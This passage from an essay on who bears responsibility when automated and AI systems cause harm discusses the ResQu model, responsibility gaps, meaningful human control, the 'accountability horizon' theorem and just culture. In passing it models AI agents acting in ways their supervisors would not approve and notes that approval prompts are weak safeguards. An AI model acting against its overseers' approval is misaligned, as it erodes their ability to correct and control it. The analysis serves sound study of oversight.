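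The earlier choice has to meet the same conditions of knowledge and control. Suppose two control-room workers sleep through an alarm. One stayed up all day at a wedding, and the other had just worked a double shift on the employer's orders. They were equally unable to respond, but the wedding guest is much more to blame. We also cannot trace blame back indefinitely. Someone who takes a job as a safety driver usually has no reason to foresee that months of monotony will wear down their attention.

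An operator can also be able to prevent a harm, fail to do so, and not be to blame. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an abstract example that could describe a bank clerk reviewing payments. One payment in five is fraudulent. The bank's software flags 69 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 7 per cent of the honest ones. The software then flags a payment that looks completely normal to the clerk. The chance of fraud is 72 per cent based on the flag alone, 1 per cent based on the clerk's own evidence alone, and 8 per cent when the two are combined correctly.

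In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, blocking an honest payment loses 10, and letting a fraud through loses 20. The expected value of blocking the payment is 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4, and the expected value of approving it is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6. The clerk approves the payment, which turns out to be a fraud. The clerk could have stopped it by following the software, but approving was clearly the better decision. Even a clerk who always decides this well will be wrong in 8 per cent of such cases.

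People can also have to pay, or lose a job, without deserving blame. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether the resignations were justified, since such systems produce so many false alarms. One answer is that people accept senior posts partly on the understanding that they will leave after a disaster, so their resignations can be appropriate even if their decisions were reasonable.

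The philosopher Bernard Williams described another way of taking responsibility without fault. He imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander will not. Other people will rightly try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. He may want to apologise or help the family, but this doesn't mean anybody should punish him. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on rescue and military drones, describes research on remote operators who feel remorse although they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. An employer should not treat such remorse as an admission of fault.

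Finally, ability comes in degrees. A low chance of success reduces how much of the harm we can attribute to an operator, but it does not excuse them from trying. Suppose pulling a sticky lever has a one in ten chance of stopping a runaway machine. One guard pulls it and the machine keeps running, while another does not bother to pull it. The second guard's omission reduces the victim's chance of survival by only ten percentage points, so it probably makes no difference. It is still a serious failure, because the guard had no good reason not to try.

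### Measuring what the operator adds

Engineers have tried to measure how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define an operator's share as the part of their behaviour that nobody could predict from the machine's output. Let Y be the machine's output, such as "alert" or "no alert", and X the operator's action. Then:

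Share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine indicated. H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The share runs from 0, when the machine's output completely determines the action, to 1, when the output makes no difference to it.

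Suppose a machine raises an alert half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If an operator always follows it, there is no uncertainty about the operator's action once we know the machine's output, so the share is zero. Another operator follows it 95 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.286 bits. This operator still acts half the time overall, so H(X) is 1 bit and the share is 29 per cent.

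| Operator | How often the machine raises an alert | Uncertainty once we know the output, in bits | Total uncertainty about the action, in bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Departs from it 5% of the time | 50% | 0.286 | 1 | 29% |
| Departs from it 5% of the time | 10% | 0.286 | 0.584 | 49% |

The share is much larger than 5 per cent because rare departures are hard to predict. The share also depends on the operator's surroundings. In the last row, the operator has the same habit but alerts are rarer, so the machine accounts for less of the variation in what the operator does.

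Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets for an operator to accept or reject. They assumed the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. It made no difference whether the operator was in the loop or on the loop, but the model ignores time, which is often the main difference between the two. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with how participants behaved and how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine. They relied on it less than they should have.

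*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and shows a full tank as empty. If the operator believes the sensor and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

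Each tank produces 4.8 genuine alerts a day, so 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct. The operators think that their own judgement of whether a tank is empty, without the sensor, is right about 90 per cent of the time. But even when an operator suspects after an alert that a tank still has milk in it, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Climbing up to check an empty tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full one costs about 5,040. When an operator is suspicious, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 shekels for flushing. The best policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share zero.

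The researchers then told five people at the factory about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk, and asked how responsible that operator was. The control-room operator thought the responsibility was low, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all thought it was full or nearly full. Five people are too few to support a general claim.

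The supervisor complained, reasonably enough, that the operator could have called to ask. The researchers' calculation did not include this option. But the 30 tanks produce 144 alerts a day in total, and only one in 4,000 is false. Calling about every alert would save an average of about 1.3 shekels per alert, which is hardly worth the interruption, so the operator's decision still looks sensible.

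These shares do not measure blame. The dairy operator has a share of zero but pressed the button that ruined the milk, and so was a cause of the loss in the ordinary sense. A radiologist who accepted every AI result without looking at the scan would also have a share of zero, but would deserve blame for not looking. The operator who departs from the machine 5 per cent of the time has a share of 29 per cent whether the departures are corrections or careless mistakes.

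The bank clerk shows the opposite mismatch. On a related measure for single decisions, the clerk supplied 79 per cent of the information behind the choice. Douer and Meyer therefore add a separate score for how reasonable the action was, and the clerk gets the maximum score. The original formula is most useful before an accident, when an employer can use it to identify a job that leaves the operator with nothing to contribute.

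### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns fails, there may be nobody to blame. He called this a responsibility gap. The machine's makers cannot predict what it will do after training, and its operators cannot control it, so neither meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that it was unpredictable, or an officer who did not choose the target, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

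In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps, which Longo summarises. A program that wrongly accuses a family of benefit fraud could produce all four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Every employee acted reasonably on what they knew |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the decision to those affected | The caseworker cannot tell the family why the program flagged them |
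| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The minister cannot tell parliament how the program works |
| Active responsibility | Somebody aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Nobody has the job of looking for false accusations |

Separating the gaps is useful because they need different remedies. The government could close the active gap by giving somebody the time and authority to look for errors, even if nobody deserved blame for the first error. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, use a similar example to argue that fairness depends on whether staff may depart from the algorithm's advice and whether citizens can appeal, as well as on the algorithm itself.

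### Meaningful human control

The best-known proposal for closing these gaps is meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, according to *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, called tracking (the system responds to human reasons) and tracing (its behaviour leads back to somebody who understands it). According to Longo, tracking also requires the system to represent the facts accurately.

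Uber's test car failed on both parts of tracking. Its software never represented Herzberg as crossing the road, and the one-second delay stopped the car from responding to a strong reason to brake. But the crash can be traced to the engineers who designed the delay, as well as to the driver.

Douer and Meyer, by contrast, assume that human control is meaningful only if the operator has some causal share in the outcome. By that standard, the dairy operator has no meaningful control. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, the dairy might still be under meaningful control if its managers understood the sensors' error rate and decided to accept it. Their standard fits systems that people control mainly through design, but a company could more easily use it to justify giving operators a job with no real power.

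*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that putting the idea into practice may require designers to limit a system's speed or scope to what a supervisor can manage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting agents, so designers may have to build in limits before deployment.

### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap to close. In 2019 Johannes Himmelreich argued that commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because they control whether to deploy it. They cannot predict each shot, just as they cannot predict everything their soldiers do. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, since we already hold people responsible in several ways, some of which concern putting things right afterwards. In 2022 Peter Königs questioned why a gap would be a problem even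 if it existed. In *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga describe this position as the view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

Himmelreich's argument works best when the person who deploys a system knows roughly how it can go wrong. It is weaker for a junior employee who runs an agent with permissions that another team set. Königs is right that society copes with many harms that are nobody's fault, such as lightning strikes. But a company can choose to create a blameless harm by building a system that nobody understands, and it would then benefit from its own ignorance. In that case we can often trace blame to the decision to use the system.

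Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant made a deeper objection in 2024. They pointed to psychologists' findings that people often do not know why they act as they do and have limited control over their behaviour. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, nobody would be responsible for much, with or without AI. They think holding people responsible is justified partly because it helps them become better at responding to reasons. They worry about a different gap, which is that people are vulnerable to AI systems in ways that the systems are not vulnerable to people.

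Longo takes a similar view, based on the philosopher Maureen Sie's comparison of moral life to taking part in traffic. Drivers do not deliberate over every movement, but they can recognise the relevant reasons, respond to them and answer for what they do.

This objection rules out a demanding reading of premise 1. To be excused, operators must show that they lacked the knowledge or control we ordinarily expect of people in their position. Failing to understand the whole system is not an excuse, because nobody understands the whole of anything complicated. The remote operator with the dead link can easily meet this standard, but a software developer who approved an obviously dangerous command cannot meet it merely by pointing out that neural networks are opaque.

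### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove mathematically that accountability becomes impossible when AI agents are independent enough. They consider a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility among its members:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members who causally affected the outcome get a share |
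| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given their own action |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member's share is above some minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100 per cent |

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns loops, in which a person's actions influence an AI agent and the agent's actions influence the person in turn. They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if the least autonomous AI agent in a loop has autonomy A, nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − A.

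The foreseeability bound limits each share to 1 − A, so the shares of n members add up to at most n(1 − A). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when A is greater than 1 − 1/n. This threshold is called the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three, the horizon is two-thirds. If A is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

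In their worked examples, an imagined hospital system has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the horizon, and a system of trading agents has 0.621, just below it. They also ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that these check only whether the model is consistent with itself.

The result depends almost entirely on the axioms, of which the foreseeability bound is the hardest to accept. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at another person and kills them. The shooter could have predicted the death with a probability of only one in six, so the bound limits their responsibility to 17 per cent. Nobody else was involved, so completeness fails even in a case with no AI or loop. Most people would say the shooter is fully to blame. In both law and ordinary morality, blame depends on whether someone could foresee a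 serious risk, and it does not shrink in proportion to the probability of that risk.

The revolver case is also a problem for the other half of the theorem, that accountability is always possible below the horizon. To prove this, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. They take this assumption from a test for causation, which doesn't measure how well anyone can predict.

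Under completeness, responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up. That suits compensation, since a victim should not receive the money twice, but blame is not a fixed amount. In the hospital experiment, participants held the board more responsible for a badly controlled system without holding the nurse any less responsible.

The attributability axiom raises a further problem because the model defines the loop so that nobody outside it affects the outcomes in question. This leaves out the managers who decided to use the agents and the engineers who designed them. Elish complained that accident reports overlook these people. The AI agents inside the loop can receive shares, even though Porter and colleagues argue that a machine cannot be morally or legally responsible.

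Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group as a whole can be responsible for what it causes. So the theorem gives a reason to hold companies responsible as well as individuals, but it does not show that nobody can be held responsible.

### Many hands

People had trouble assigning blame within large organisations long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Longo lists the excuses people might give after an AI system does harm. The designers could say that they only built an early framework, the data scientists that they only chose the best metrics, the testers that the system met the requirements, the managers that they relied on experts, the lawmakers that they required certification,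 and the operator that the system acted by itself.

All these statements could be true without excusing everybody. A tester who confirmed that a system met its requirements has a good excuse if the requirements looked sound, but a poor one if the tester knew the requirements didn't cover pedestrians outside crosswalks. Several people can also be fully to blame for the same harm. If two mechanics are each supposed to check a door and neither does, either could have prevented the resulting accident, and neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

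Critics of moral crumple zones want investigators to look beyond the operator to the system. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that armed forces tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples". Crawford argues that many of these deaths result from rules of engagement and standard procedures that the institution chose. Devitt adds the term "cooked apples" for decent people whom an institution puts in an impossible position.

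But blaming the system can let everybody off. People may accept that "the culture was at fault" because this accuses nobody in particular. Investigators can avoid the problem by naming the decisions that were made. Instead of writing "Uber had a poor safety culture", they can write "somebody removed the second person from each car" and "nobody regularly checked the recordings". They can then ask what the people who made each decision knew and what else they could have done.

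Sometimes there will be no culprit to find, because small, reasonable decisions added up to a dangerous result. The organisation may still owe compensation and a safer system. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as morally responsible, though they think this responsibility reduces to that of the people in them. Devitt mentions the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt. That may limit the point of blaming one, but an organisation can still pay compensation and change.

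### Just culture and the substitution test

Organisations have to judge their own staff after an error, usually without a court. Punishing every mistake stops people reporting mistakes, so nobody learns from them, but punishing nothing lets reckless people carry on. Safety specialists call a policy between these extremes a "just culture". Since 1976, for example, American pilots have been able to report unintentional rule violations to a confidential scheme run by NASA. Reporting promptly can protect them from a penalty, but not if they committed a crime or had an accident.

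In one common version, from the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, managers should support a person who made a slip, coach one who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and discipline one who consciously took an unjustifiable risk. Longo reports a slightly different version by Sie, which also covers people who broke a rule because they reasonably disagreed with it.

To decide who belongs in which group, managers can use the substitution test, which the pilot and researcher Neil Johnston proposed in the 1990s. They ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, without knowing the outcome. If so, blaming the individual is probably a mistake. If not, managers still have to ask whether the person had worse training or support than the colleague.

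Experiments can sometimes show how real people act in the operator's place, so that the substitution test doesn't have to rely on an imagined colleague. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, 86 per cent of the testers did not refuse the dangerous command. An employee who approved a similar command in similar conditions would easily pass the test. The result also shows that the approval step was a weak safeguard, as we would expect from the argument about safety.

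The test works less well where bad practice is common. If most safety drivers looked at their phones, a driver who did so would pass, even though all of them knew the rule. The test shows how people usually behave, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. It also requires a threshold, because a mistake that 30 per cent of colleagues would have made is neither rare nor universal.

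The test can also apply to managers and companies. Uber does badly, because competitors such as Cruise kept two people in each test car after Uber had switched to one. Tesla does better on its decision to let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, since hardly any other carmaker at the time restricted where its system worked.

Common practice is not a complete defence for a company, though. In 1928 two American tugs sailed into a storm and lost the coal barges they were towing. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains had missed the weather reports. Tugs did not yet generally carry such radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.
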